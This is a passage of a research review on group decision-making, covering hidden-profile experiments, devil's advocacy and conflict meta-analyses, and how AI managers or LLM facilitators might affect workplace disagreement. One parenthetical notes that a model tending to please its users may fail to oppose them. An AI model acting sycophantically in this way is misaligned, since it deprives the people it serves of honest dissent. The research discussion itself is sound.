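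The main result is fragile. The difference between 7 percent and 26 percent has a p-value of .044, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred if disagreement made no difference. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen C, the same test would give a p-value of about .11, above the usual .05 cutoff for statistical significance. The evidence that a correct dissenter helps is stronger, with a p-value of .001.

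Assignment to groups wasn't fully random, either. Whenever they could, the experimenters formed groups whose members agreed, because such groups rarely arose by chance, and a group with a correct dissenter needed someone who already preferred C. Those people had preferred C after reading a sheet that made it look worst. They may have been better judges or more stubborn ones, and this may explain some of the 62 percent.

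The participants were also students with no manager to please and nothing to lose by speaking. They had no obvious reason to hide their preferences, whereas members of real organizations often do, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note. The experiment measures what disagreement is worth when people are free to voice it. (It also used people who believed what they argued, unlike the studies of assigned dissent in the next section.)

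The last row of the table matters as much as the others to a company considering an AI manager, because groups with full information were right every time without needing disagreement. If groups fail only because members don't share what they know, software that gathers that information would help far more than a dissenter. Whether it would work depends on why groups fail, and two other lines of research give different answers.

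### People who discount what they hear

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested individuals instead of groups. Participants read partial information about job candidates and chose one. Each then read the transcript of a discussion in which every fact came out. Most of those whose first information had been misleading still did not choose the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better information than facts that contradicted it, and this bias accounted for their failure to switch.

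The transcripts showed the other speakers confirming common facts, so participants might have been following those confirmations. Faulmüller and colleagues repeated the experiment with participants who initially preferred one wrong candidate while the confirmed facts favored another wrong candidate. Of these participants, 58 percent kept their first choice, 19 percent switched to the candidate favored by the confirmed facts, and only 23 percent chose the best candidate.

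In a second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues replaced the transcript with plain lists. Some participants read one list, chose a candidate, and then received their imaginary colleagues' two lists. Others received the same three lists at once and chose only after reading them all.

| What participants did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Read one list, chose, then read the other two and chose again | 25% |
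| Read all three lists before choosing | 78% |
| Read one complete list before choosing | 87% |
| Read one list each, chose, then discussed in groups of three | 7% |

People in the top two rows read the same facts and had as long as they liked to study them. The main difference was that those in the top row had already made up their minds. But the experimenters also called the first list "your information" for people who chose early, and people tend to think better of information they regard as their own. The samples are small, with 15 to 18 people or groups in each row.

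Faulmüller and colleagues also calculated how often a group of three would find the right answer if its members shared every fact but each had only the 25 percent chance of recognizing that answer. Under majority rule, the group would succeed 16 percent of the time. Even if one member who saw the answer could always persuade the others, it would succeed only 58 percent of the time (1 − 0.75³).

Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation* that people who knew they were in the majority judged private facts with more bias than people in the minority did, and solved fewer hidden profiles. Disagreement may therefore help people weigh facts fairly as well as bring them out.

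### People who forget or misremember

Hidden-profile experiments usually take away participants' notes before the discussion. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009) asked how much of the failure comes from memory. They also gave every fact a dollar value so that participants couldn't reasonably disagree about its importance. A group of four earned $1 for each good rating of the candidate it chose and lost 50 cents for each bad one.

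All 12 groups whose members could bring their notes chose the best candidate, compared with 2 of the 18 groups without notes. The rounds with notes always came last, so practice may have helped a little, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Participants without notes remembered only about a third of what they had read. The economists calculated that members would have needed to remember at least 58 percent for their group to have an even chance of choosing the best candidate, assuming they shared everything they remembered and made no mistakes.

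A second experiment cut the number of ratings per candidate from 16 to 7. Participants now remembered 85 percent correctly, which should have let groups succeed 78 percent of the time, but they succeeded only 35 percent of the time. Lightle and colleagues traced much of the gap to people misremembering facts, such as recalling a candidate's bad rating as a good one. When someone misremembered a common fact, the rest of the group corrected it in 124 of 141 cases, but nobody could correct a mistake about a private fact. Because the private facts favor the best candidate, discussion corrected errors that hurt the other candidates but not errors that hurt the best one.

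In most rounds, the best candidate had four good ratings, each known to a different member. At the average recall rate of 85%, the members would remember all four ratings going into the discussion only about half the time (0.85⁴ = 0.52). If all four members had read the same fact, at least one would almost always remember it.

The paper's abstract attributes the failures "primarily" to mistakes in recall, but its estimate accounts for just under half of the failures in the second experiment. If groups had been able to correct private facts as often as common ones, their success rate would have risen from 35 percent to about 67 percent. Lightle and colleagues also found that correcting errors could explain why groups spend so long on common facts, since members' memories can conflict only on those.

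These participants showed little of the stubbornness that Faulmüller and colleagues found. In the second experiment, 93 percent of groups picked the candidate with the highest total on their shared checklist, or one tied for highest, whatever they had preferred before. The prices probably explain the difference, because a participant can't discount a fact worth exactly $1 the way they can decide that a professor's helpfulness isn't very important. Most workplace decisions are more like choosing the professor, so memory may matter less in them and discounting more.

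### What to expect from an AI that pools everyone's facts

Suppose the store's software asks each employee what they know about the possible delivery days and sends everyone a complete list. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, reviewed more than 25 years of research and concluded that groups need to discuss and process information with enough effort and little bias. The software can take over much of the discussion, but people or software still have to process the list.

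If groups fail mainly because facts never come up, the list should bring them close to the success rate of groups with full information, whether or not anyone disagrees. But the software would have to be thorough. The students who agreed left out nearly half the facts, even though the experimenters had told them that each member knew something unique. A system that asks only which day people prefer and why would probably miss the same facts. Asking everyone for the advantages and drawbacks of every day, including the days nobody wants, would work better.

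If people discount facts that contradict their preferences, when they see the list matters more than whether it is complete. Employees who have already settled on Monday may read about the full cold room and decide that it isn't much of a problem, but they might choose Thursday if they saw the list before forming a preference. An owner who reads the list after announcing a favorite has the same problem. Software that opens its message with "most of the team prefers Monday" could make the discounting worse, since people who know they are in the majority judge private facts less fairly. Letting the software choose would keep the employees' attachment to their first choice out of the decision, but a system that forms a tentative answer early might also give too little weight to facts that contradict it. Researchers can test this by giving hidden profiles to AI agents.

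If faulty memory is the cause, written records can solve much of the problem without any dissent. But a system that compiles these records by interviewing people will collect their mistakes along with their facts, and a confident summary won't show which is which. Lightle and colleagues recommend that more than one person know each important fact. An AI manager that divides work efficiently may instead leave each fact with a single employee. It would then need to check what the stockroom worker says against another source, such as the temperature log or the delivery notes.

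All three predictions assume that people can recognize a relevant fact when the software prompts them for it. In the experiments, every relevant fact was already written on someone's sheet. A cashier knows hundreds of things about Mondays and may not connect the line of customers with the delivery until a colleague proposes unloading the truck at that hour. Disagreement could help people make that connection, but experiments in which participants receive the facts in advance can't measure this benefit.

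## Studies of devil's advocates, human and AI

When all three people at the store prefer Monday, nobody has a reason to argue for Thursday, but the company could ask one of them to do it anyway. The Catholic Church created an office for this in 1587. Its holder, the devil's advocate, had to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church dropped the office in 1983, and when it considered Mother Teresa, it instead heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, a critic who had called her a fraud. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). She prefers hearing from a real critic to assigning someone the role, although the Church decided that Hitchens's argument was irrelevant.

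If an appointed devil's advocate works as well as a sincere dissenter, a company loses little when an AI manager suppresses spontaneous disagreement, because the company can assign someone, or perhaps another piece of software, to argue the other side.

### Criticism with and without a second plan

In devil's advocacy, one side draws up a plan and the other attacks it. At the store, the supervisor might write the case for Monday, and the cashier would have to find its flaws.

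Dialectical inquiry also requires a second plan. The supervisor lists the assumptions behind a Monday delivery, for example that the store will have room for the goods. The cashier assumes the opposite of each one and works out the best plan on that basis, which might be a Thursday delivery. The two sides debate the assumptions and decide which ones they believe before choosing a day. Cosier called the second plan the fundamental difference between the methods and suggested that a group might get the same benefits from criticism alone.

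Researchers usually compare these methods with one of two alternatives. In the consensus approach, a group talks until it agrees. In the "expert" approach, managers decide using analyses and proposals from staff experts. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) described the expert approach as the traditional one. A supervisor who approves a schedule proposed by software is deciding in a similar way.

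### Better decisions, less happy groups

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus in the laboratory. Groups that used either method made better recommendations than the consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. A company would have to weigh these drawbacks against the better decision, especially when the same people must carry it out. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same advantage in decision quality among middle managers who did strategic planning.

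In Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocacy, people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not, according to a summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003).

Studies disagree on whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in 25 groups, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce their plans. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk also found devil's advocacy superior, whether groups met face to face or communicated by computer.

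The choice of task may explain some of these differences. Many early comparisons used exercises in which people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, argued that biases in those tasks had affected the results. Predicting a number gives people few assumptions to argue about, so such tasks are poorly suited to testing a method for exposing assumptions.

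In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies from the previous fifty years. Experiments, mostly on students, favored devil's advocacy, while case and field studies of practicing managers supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad pointed out that the field studies involved leaders and the experiments did not. A manager who chooses to organize two rival plans may also be more willing to listen to them, so the field studies can't show how much the procedure contributed.

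The gains can also be small. Collins's *Improving deliberation* quotes an account of an experiment in which groups of five students forecast a store's sales. Some groups had to think of reasons why sales might be higher or lower than the average of their individual estimates. This exercise, which resembles dialectical inquiry but is milder and has no rival plan, reduced their forecasting error by 1.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for ordinary discussion. The groups' best individual forecasters had errors 11.6 percent lower than that of the average estimate, so identifying them would have helped far more than the debate did.

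### An advocate who doesn't know the missing fact

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) tested whether an appointed critic can help a group solve a hidden profile. They knew of no earlier study of devil's advocacy in groups whose members held different information. They gave groups a murder mystery to solve and, in one of two conditions, told one member to question assumptions, probe the group's reasoning and encourage people to think differently. Roberto (2012) reported on his blog that the groups with an advocate did much better.

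In the store example, a supervisor assigned to argue against Monday would have a reason to mention the extra worker on Thursdays, which might otherwise never come up. The supervisor knows nothing about the cold room but could ask what might go wrong with a Monday delivery, and the stockroom worker could answer. An advocate can therefore help without knowing the missing facts, as long as the people who know them respond.

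Waddell and colleagues warned that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning the facts everyone shares point more firmly to the wrong answer. They also recommended the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking. That limits its value as a substitute, since a team that has stopped arguing because software makes its decisions may have lost those norms.

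### When everyone knows the objector was asked to object

The studies described so far compare an appointed critic with no critic. Nemeth and her colleagues compared appointed critics with sincere ones in two experiments published in 2001.

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight ranges from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant favored less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the other three were prewritten. In them, two of the others agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Participants who saw the dissent were told either that it was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were the same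 in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, so the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

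In the second experiment, groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. The dissenter, who worked for the experimenters, again used the same script throughout, but the information participants had about her varied.

| What participants knew about the dissenter | Effect on their solutions |
|---|---|
| She believed her position, and nobody had asked her to argue it | More solutions, and more creative ones |
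| She was a devil's advocate who believed her position | No significant effect |
| She was a devil's advocate who believed the opposite | No significant effect |
| She was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown | No significant effect |

Sincerity alone can't be what makes dissent work, although a common explanation for such results is that people discount an objector who doesn't mean what she says. Participants knew that the advocate in the second row meant what she said, and her arguments still had no significant effect.

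Another reason Nemeth gave is that someone who objects on instruction shows none of the courage of someone who speaks up unasked. This makes sense in economic terms, because a cook who risks annoying the supervisor probably thinks the problem on Friday is serious, whereas a cook who objects because it is their turn has given no such sign. Her other reason, which she also gave in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with a person who is playing a part, because there is no point in trying to change their mind.

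Because the experimenters wrote the arguments, these experiments measured how people react to dissent labeled as appointed, not how well an appointed advocate argues. A Business Standard *Book Extract* argues that appointed advocates have little to gain from winning and can do their duty while letting the majority refute them. If so, the gap between appointed and sincere dissent is wider in real meetings than in the experiments.

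However, Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and a jury award for pain and suffering has no correct answer. An advocate did help with the murder mystery, which has a correct answer. The two sets of findings are compatible, since an appointed critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared genuine dissent with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The study measured how much each group sought out information that supported its favorite option. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Confidence explained part of the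 effect, presumably because people feel less certain when they discover that a colleague disagrees, and so are more willing to read the other side.

The researchers asked people what they preferred before deciding whom to group together, as Schulz-Hardt and others later did in the pilot-selection experiment, so the groups didn't need anyone with unusual courage. Software that assigns people to teams could also ask for their preferences first.

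An appointed devil's advocate may be most useful where some real disagreement already exists. In Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups that both disagreed at the start and used a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing alternative. Perhaps the role gave a member who already had doubts permission to press them.

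Nemeth allows a partial exception. At an investment company she describes to Behavioral Scientist, people who have decided to buy a stock must first spend several days writing a case against the decision and then answer questions about it. She calls this "a clone of authentic dissent". This is one company's practice, with no comparison group, but it takes far more effort than playing a role for ten minutes. Collins describes the evidence on devil's advocacy as mixed and notes that little of it comes from real organizations.

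### An AI that makes up its own objections

A language model can write several pages against a decision in a minute, at almost no cost and without making enemies. But it risks nothing by doing so, and everyone knows that somebody set it up to object. Nemeth's results suggest that people will discount its arguments.

Chiang and colleagues (2024) tried language models as devil's advocates in groups that were receiving recommendations from another AI system. Some versions argued against the majority's opinion and others argued against the AI's recommendation. Those that argued against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. A company with an AI manager would probably want this kind of advocate, since the manager's recommendation is what employees are most likely to accept without argument.

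Soohwan Lee and a team in South Korea studied groups in which one person has less power than the rest. In Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, 48 people in 12 groups of four chatted online. Three members of each group were "seniors" and one was a "junior". The seniors expected a gift card worth 20,000 won and the junior one worth 15,000, with another 5,000 if the seniors approved of the junior's contribution. (Everyone received 20,000 in the end.)

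Each group had 20 minutes to choose whom to promote and another 20 to choose a contractor. The instructions gave seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and juniors reasons to prefer a bold one. In one of the two discussions, about every eight messages, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized the emerging consensus and posted a gentle question or counterargument.

On a seven-point scale, juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.92 without the AI to 4.68 with it, and their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Seniors' ratings also rose, but by less. Juniors' psychological safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08, a change small enough to be due to chance, while seniors' stayed at about 6.

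The experiment can't show whether the AI improved decisions, because neither task had a right answer. In the team's larger study the following year, about 80 percent of the final decisions matched the seniors' preference, and the AI's counterarguments left decisions largely unchanged. This is almost the opposite of the 1986 result, in which conflict led groups to better decisions that they liked less. Here the juniors felt better about the decisions, which still went against them about as often as before, so a company that judged its AI advocate by a satisfaction survey would consider it a success.

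An AI that objects on a schedule also removes a useful signal. When the three judges split over an invoice, the owner knew to check it again. An AI that objects after every eighth message does so whether the group is right or wrong. Its objections may contain good points, but the owner can't treat the fact that it objected as evidence of a mistake.

Seniors in the larger study also noticed that the AI's position moved as the consensus did. This follows from the job, since an advocate that always opposes the current favorite has to change sides when the group does. Persistence is part of what Nemeth thinks makes a dissenter persuasive, and an AI with these instructions can't persist. (A model that tends to please its users might have trouble opposing them at all, a problem that experiments on sycophancy address.)

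The designers of such systems also have to stop them from inventing evidence. The facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) helps groups choose among job applicants. When it plays devil's advocate, it picks a rival to the current favorite and argues for that applicant in at most 75 words. It is instructed not to make up an applicant's attributes, judge which attributes matter most or reveal which information is private. It also can't cite attributes if the group hasn't yet discussed any. An AI with this last restriction could remind the store's employees of something they had overlooked in their own discussion, but it could only ask about the cold room.

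### An AI that passes on someone else's

The stockroom worker already knows about the cold room and may only be afraid to mention it. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system that Lee's team designed for this situation. The system takes a member's private objection and restates it as the AI's own. The group then hears an objection that a member actually holds, and it can include a fact that no AI could have made up.

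Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, compared the two approaches with 96 people in 24 groups, using the same roles and tasks. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In the AI discussion, 12 groups had an AI that posted only its own counterarguments. In the other 12, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted among its own counterarguments. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part but not that it could speak for the junior. The researchers mixed the two kinds of message because an ordinary anonymous channel reveals that somebody in the group disagrees, and in a group of four with one junior it isn't hard to guess who.

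The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | No AI | AI's own objections | Own objections plus relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The researchers had expected the relay to make juniors feel safest, but it did the opposite. Juniors with the relay typed more but didn't send more messages. They typed about 709 characters, compared with 578 without AI, and that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

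Interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the AI had written the objection itself, being ignored did the junior no harm, but when it relayed a junior's opinion, the junior watched the group dismiss it and couldn't defend it without revealing whose it was. Some juniors also found the AI's paraphrase too formal, or struggled to keep up with the discussion while writing to the AI and waiting up to eight turns for it to speak.

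The 2026 study appears to include the 12 groups from the 2025 study, so it isn't an independent replication. In both, juniors who faced only the AI's own objections have the same average for psychological safety, 4.08, and the same standard deviation. The figures for satisfaction with the outcome also match. If the earlier groups are included, the table understates the harm from the relay. The juniors in those groups averaged 3.67 without AI, so the other 12 must have averaged 4.83 for all 24 to average 4.25. Their rating then fell from 4.83 to 3.17 when they used the relay. With only 12 juniors on each side, though, a few unhappy people could account for a good part of the difference.

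The seniors' reaction may have been reasonable. Suppose one in five of the AI's messages relays a junior's objection and the rest are objections the AI invented. If half of the juniors' objections are right, but only one in ten of the AI's are, a senior who can't tell them apart should expect any given message to be right 18 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1). The invented objections protect the junior by hiding which objections are real, but the more of them the AI sends, the less reason a senior has to pay attention to the junior's.

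This problem comes from disguising the source, which a relay doesn't have to do. It could label the objection as coming from a member of the group without identifying which one. Several participants told Lee and colleagues that they might have paid more attention to messages they thought a person had written. The researchers suggest that labeling an anonymous message as human might give it more weight, but they didn't test this. Such a label would reveal much less about the sender in a large company than in a group with one junior member.

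The juniors' objections were also weaker than many real ones. They preferred the bold option because of the experimenters' instructions, and the tasks gave them no decisive fact that the seniors lacked. Seniors who ignored the AI's message therefore missed an opinion about how much risk to take. They might respond differently to a message that the cold room is full on Mondays, because they could check it.

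## Studies relating conflict to performance in working teams

In most of the experiments, groups that disagreed made better decisions. But researchers who survey working teams tend to find that teams reporting more conflict perform worse. These surveys are the best evidence that a company could let an AI manager eliminate much of its conflict without losing anything.

These studies usually have team members rate the conflict in their team on a questionnaire, and the researchers average the ratings into a team score. Most studies use questions by the management researcher Karen Jehn, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) quote in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*. For task conflict, members answer questions such as how often people in the group disagree about the work. For relationship conflict, they answer questions about friction, anger and personality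 clashes. The researchers compare each team's scores with its performance, measured by output, profits, supervisors' ratings or the members' own opinion.

Jehn (1995), in *A Multimethod Examination of the Benefits and Detriments of Intragroup Conflict*, studied 105 work groups and management teams to find out whether conflict can be beneficial. The effect of task conflict depended on how routine the work was. Groups doing routine work already have a procedure that works, so arguing about it mostly gets in the way. Groups without a standard solution have more to gain from examining the problem closely. On this view, restaurant staff should debate a wedding menu but not how to load the dishwasher. By 2000, management textbooks taught that task conflict is largely useful and relationship conflict harmful.

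### Four meta-analyses

De Dreu and Weingart tested the textbooks' claim by combining the results of 30 studies. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse. The average correlation with performance was −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict. The task conflict average leaves out the most extreme result, a correlation of 0.44 from Jehn's earlier study of 88 work groups, *Enhancing Effectiveness* (1994). Including it changes the average only to −0.20.

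Task conflict also appeared to hurt performance more in complex work than in routine work, the reverse of what Jehn had found. Its correlation with performance was −0.26 for project teams and 0.04 for production teams. De Dreu and Weingart suggested that conflict takes up attention, and complex work needs more attention than routine work. A little conflict might stimulate thinking, but more would soon overload people.

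Nine years later, *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found a correlation of −0.01 between task conflict and group performance. The earlier pattern reappeared when the analysis included only studies that existed in 2003, so the newer studies explain the change.

The correlation between task conflict and performance was 0.09 in top management teams and −0.21 in teams lower down, a difference hidden by the average. The correlation was also more negative in studies where task conflict was strongly linked to relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart had found the same, with a correlation of −0.35 where the two were strongly linked and −0.10 where they were not. The link was weaker among top managers, who may be better at keeping arguments about the work from becoming personal. When de Wit and colleagues statistically separated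 the effects of the three types of conflict, task conflict had a small positive link with performance (a coefficient of 0.15), but they advised caution because the studies varied so much.

*Examining the "Pros" and "Cons" of Team Conflict* (O'Neill, Allen and Hastings, 2013) covered 89 samples with 6,122 teams and about 28,000 members. It examined innovation as well as performance, and whether team members in conflict cooperated, competed or avoided one another. Yuan, Yin and Sun note in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, the largest of the four meta-analyses, that the link between conflict and performance again varied widely across settings.

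Yuan, Yin and Sun covered 268 samples and added status conflict, in which members struggle over their rank in the team. All four types of conflict correlated negatively with performance. The table compares their average correlations with the earlier ones. The numbers in parentheses are counts of teams, although a few of the 2003 studies counted individuals.

| | 2003 | 2012 | Yuan and colleagues |
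|---|---|---|---|
| Task conflict | −0.23 (1,726) | −0.01 (7,201) | −0.09 (17,667) |
| Relationship conflict | −0.22 (1,808) | −0.16 (5,369) | −0.28 (17,792) |
| Process conflict | – | −0.15 (1,752) | −0.33 (3,136) |
| Status conflict | – | – | −0.38 (1,264) |

If conflict and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.09 means that, of two randomly chosen teams, the one with more task conflict will perform worse about 53 times out of 100. It would be 50 if conflict and performance were unrelated. For relationship conflict the figure is 59, and for process conflict it is 61. These figures use correlations corrected for imprecise measurement. Without the correction, the figure for task conflict is 52.

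An average this close to zero can hide large effects in both directions. Yuan and colleagues estimated that in the middle 80 percent of settings, the correlation between task conflict and performance ranges from −0.48 to 0.30. If these correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict is associated with better performance in about 38 percent of settings.

### When task conflict goes with better performance

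The effect of task conflict depends on the kind of work, though the meta-analyses disagree about how. Yuan and colleagues found the most negative correlation between task conflict and performance in production and service teams, an estimated −0.34, compared with about −0.05 in decision-making teams. This supports Jehn's distinction and contradicts the 2003 result. The finding is relevant to AI managers because restaurants, stores and warehouses mostly do production and service work. Yuan and colleagues advise managers of such teams to prioritize effective procedures over encouraging divergent opinions.

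The correlation also depends on how success is measured. Task conflict had a correlation of −0.21 with a team's general effectiveness and 0.19 with the quality of its decisions, the outcome closest to what the laboratory experiments measured. But the figure for decision quality comes from only eight samples, and the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.29 to 0.67.

Later studies give little support to the advantage for top managers. Yuan and colleagues found no reliable difference between top management teams and others. *The Impact of Strategic Dissent on Organizational Outcomes* (2017), a meta-analysis of differing views among top managers, concluded that firms had not yet gained value from these differences.

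Another possibility is that task conflict helps only people who feel safe enough to use it. *Reaping the Benefits of Task Conflict in Teams* (Bradley, Postlethwaite and colleagues, 2012) followed 117 student teams through a semester. According to the Occupational Digest, each team had five members, who answered a survey on task conflict halfway through, and the final project served as the measure of performance. The link between task conflict and performance was more favorable in teams with greater psychological safety, but interpretations differ on how much more. A summary on the website Psych Safety describes safety as the condition under which task conflict "helps rather than harms a team", while a review in The Psychologist says that safety helped but did not decisively turn conflict into a benefit.

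*We've Got Creative Differences*, a study of 55 design teams, found that creativity required both task conflict and a climate in which members felt safe to take part. Similarly, *Ready to Rumble* (Bradley, Klotz and colleagues, 2013) found that teams of open-minded or emotionally stable people made the best use of task conflict.

People also need some influence over the decision. De Dreu and West (2001) found that minority dissent was associated with more innovation only in teams whose members took part in making decisions. Disagreeing with a colleague may give a stockroom worker a good idea about deliveries, but the store won't use it if the worker has no part in choosing the delivery day.

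How a team handles its differences seems to matter at least as much as how many it has. In a meta-analysis of 45 studies and 3,218 teams, DeChurch and colleagues found that how members dealt with their differences explained 13 percent of the variation in performance beyond what the amount of task and relationship conflict explained. By comparison, a correlation of −0.09 on its own explains less than 1 percent (0.09² = 0.008).

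### Teams that quarrel because they are failing

UIC Business, the business school of Yuan's university, covered the new meta-analysis in an article titled *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, which says that all four types of conflict "undermine team outcomes". The correlations can't establish that, because the researchers measured conflict in existing teams and did not create it.

Failure can cause conflict as well as result from it. If a store keeps running out of milk, its employees will argue about how to order it, which is task conflict, and then about whose fault it is, which is relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart thought that, in their data, conflict was probably both a cause and a result of poor performance. A difficult job can also produce arguments and poor results at once, without either causing the other.

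Measuring conflict first and performance later partly tests whether conflict harms performance. In studies that did this, Yuan and colleagues estimated a correlation of −0.03 between task conflict and performance, compared with −0.17 in studies that measured both at the same time. Much of the apparent harm may therefore arise because poor performance leads teams to argue, or because members' mood on the day affects all their answers. The correlation was also stronger when members rated their own team's performance (about −0.26) than when the rating came from another source (about −0.08).

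The data support the case against relationship conflict better than the case against task conflict. Relationship conflict's correlation with performance was nearly the same whether researchers measured performance at the same time as the conflict or later, and in studies that measured conflict more than once, the link with poor performance grew stronger over time. This does not prove that relationship conflict harms performance, since a team that was already failing before the first survey may have kept failing. But the explanation is plausible, because people who dislike each other may share less and spend time on the quarrel.

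### Arguments that the surveys count alike

A team's task conflict score measures how much its members think they disagree, but not what they learn from disagreeing. Suppose the employees in one store argue for ten minutes about a delivery day and discover that the cold room is full on Mondays. In another store, three people spend ten minutes repeating that Monday is cheaper or that Thursday feels better. Both teams could give the same answers to Jehn's questions. If a third team agrees on Monday at once, it will report no conflict, and its members may rate their decision highly because they never learn what was wrong with it.

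The wording of the survey questions seems to affect the results. Behfar and colleagues wrote a newer scale that asks about debates and discussions instead of conflicts and disagreements. The estimated correlation between task conflict and performance was about 0.17 in studies that used this scale and −0.12 in studies that used Jehn's questions. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically reliable once Yuan and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies, including the overlap between task and relationship conflict, which is much smaller on the newer scale. People asked about "conflict" may partly be reporting how unpleasant the discussion was.

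Rare benefits are also hard to see in an average, so a correlation near zero between conflict and performance doesn't show that the arguments were worthless. Suppose an argument costs a team $100 in working time, and one argument in 50 prevents a $10,000 mistake. Each argument then saves $200 on average, twice what it costs. But 82 percent of teams that have ten arguments will see only the cost (0.98¹⁰ = 0.82). In the other teams, the supervisor who rates performance may not notice that a mistake was prevented. These numbers are invented, and real arguments may prevent fewer or cheaper mistakes.

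These gaps help explain how the laboratory and field findings can both be correct. In the pilot-selection experiment, disagreement meant that members had different preferences before the meeting, which a group may settle pleasantly, whereas the surveys record friction that people noticed and remembered. The laboratory groups also faced a hidden profile, had a clear common goal and parted afterward, so members did not have to keep working with people who had criticized their ideas. Working teams probably face fewer hidden profiles and have more chances for an argument to turn into a grudge.

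Hostility may also account for part of the gap. De Dreu and Weingart describe experiments by Carnevale and Probst in which people who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly than people who expected no conflict, while people who expected a hostile negotiation thought much less flexibly. The two negotiation groups both expected disagreement and differed only in the tone they expected.

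### What an AI manager could safely remove

Process conflict is the kind that scheduling and task-assignment software is most likely to reduce, and there is little evidence that this kind of conflict helps teams perform. Of the 24 studies of process conflict and performance that de Wit and colleagues found, 19 reported a negative link, and none of the conditions they tested changed it. They suggest that disputes over assignments hurt performance because people take them personally. An employee who gets the closing shift again may feel that the supervisor doesn't respect them. Software that rotated closing shifts by a rule everyone could see might prevent both the argument and the feeling of disrespect. It could also reduce status conflict by giving people less reason to compete for the supervisor's favor, and leave fewer occasions for old grudges to resurface.

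A company would gain from software that ends quarrels only if the software removed their cause. Employees who think the rota is unfair but have nobody to argue with may resent it just as much. If a team quarrels because the store is short of staff, ending the quarrel doesn't fix the shortage. None of the correlations in these meta-analyses come from comparing teams before and after software began assigning their work, so the size of any gain is a guess.

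The cook's objection to the Friday schedule revealed that the delivery had been moved, so a company that removes all process conflict could lose useful information. It could instead let the software decide who works on Friday but require the software to ask why anyone objects.

Losing task conflict is riskier when the work is not routine and people know different things, as when a company is deciding whether to open a second branch. The surveys give little reason to expect harm from arguing about such a decision, and the experiments give some reason to expect a benefit. An AI manager that made the decision alone would also remove the participation that accompanied useful dissent in De Dreu and West's teams. If the company then checked whether its remaining dissenters contributed anything, it might well find that they did not, because they no longer had a part in the decision.

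## Experiments in which AI leads, assesses or joins human groups

Unlike the surveys of working teams, some experiments compare groups with and without an AI. Experimenters give the AI one part of a manager's or colleague's job and measure how people respond. The sessions are short and some of the workplaces are imaginary, but these experiments are still the most direct evidence on whether people speak up to software, share facts when software runs the meeting, and keep helping one another when software grades their work.

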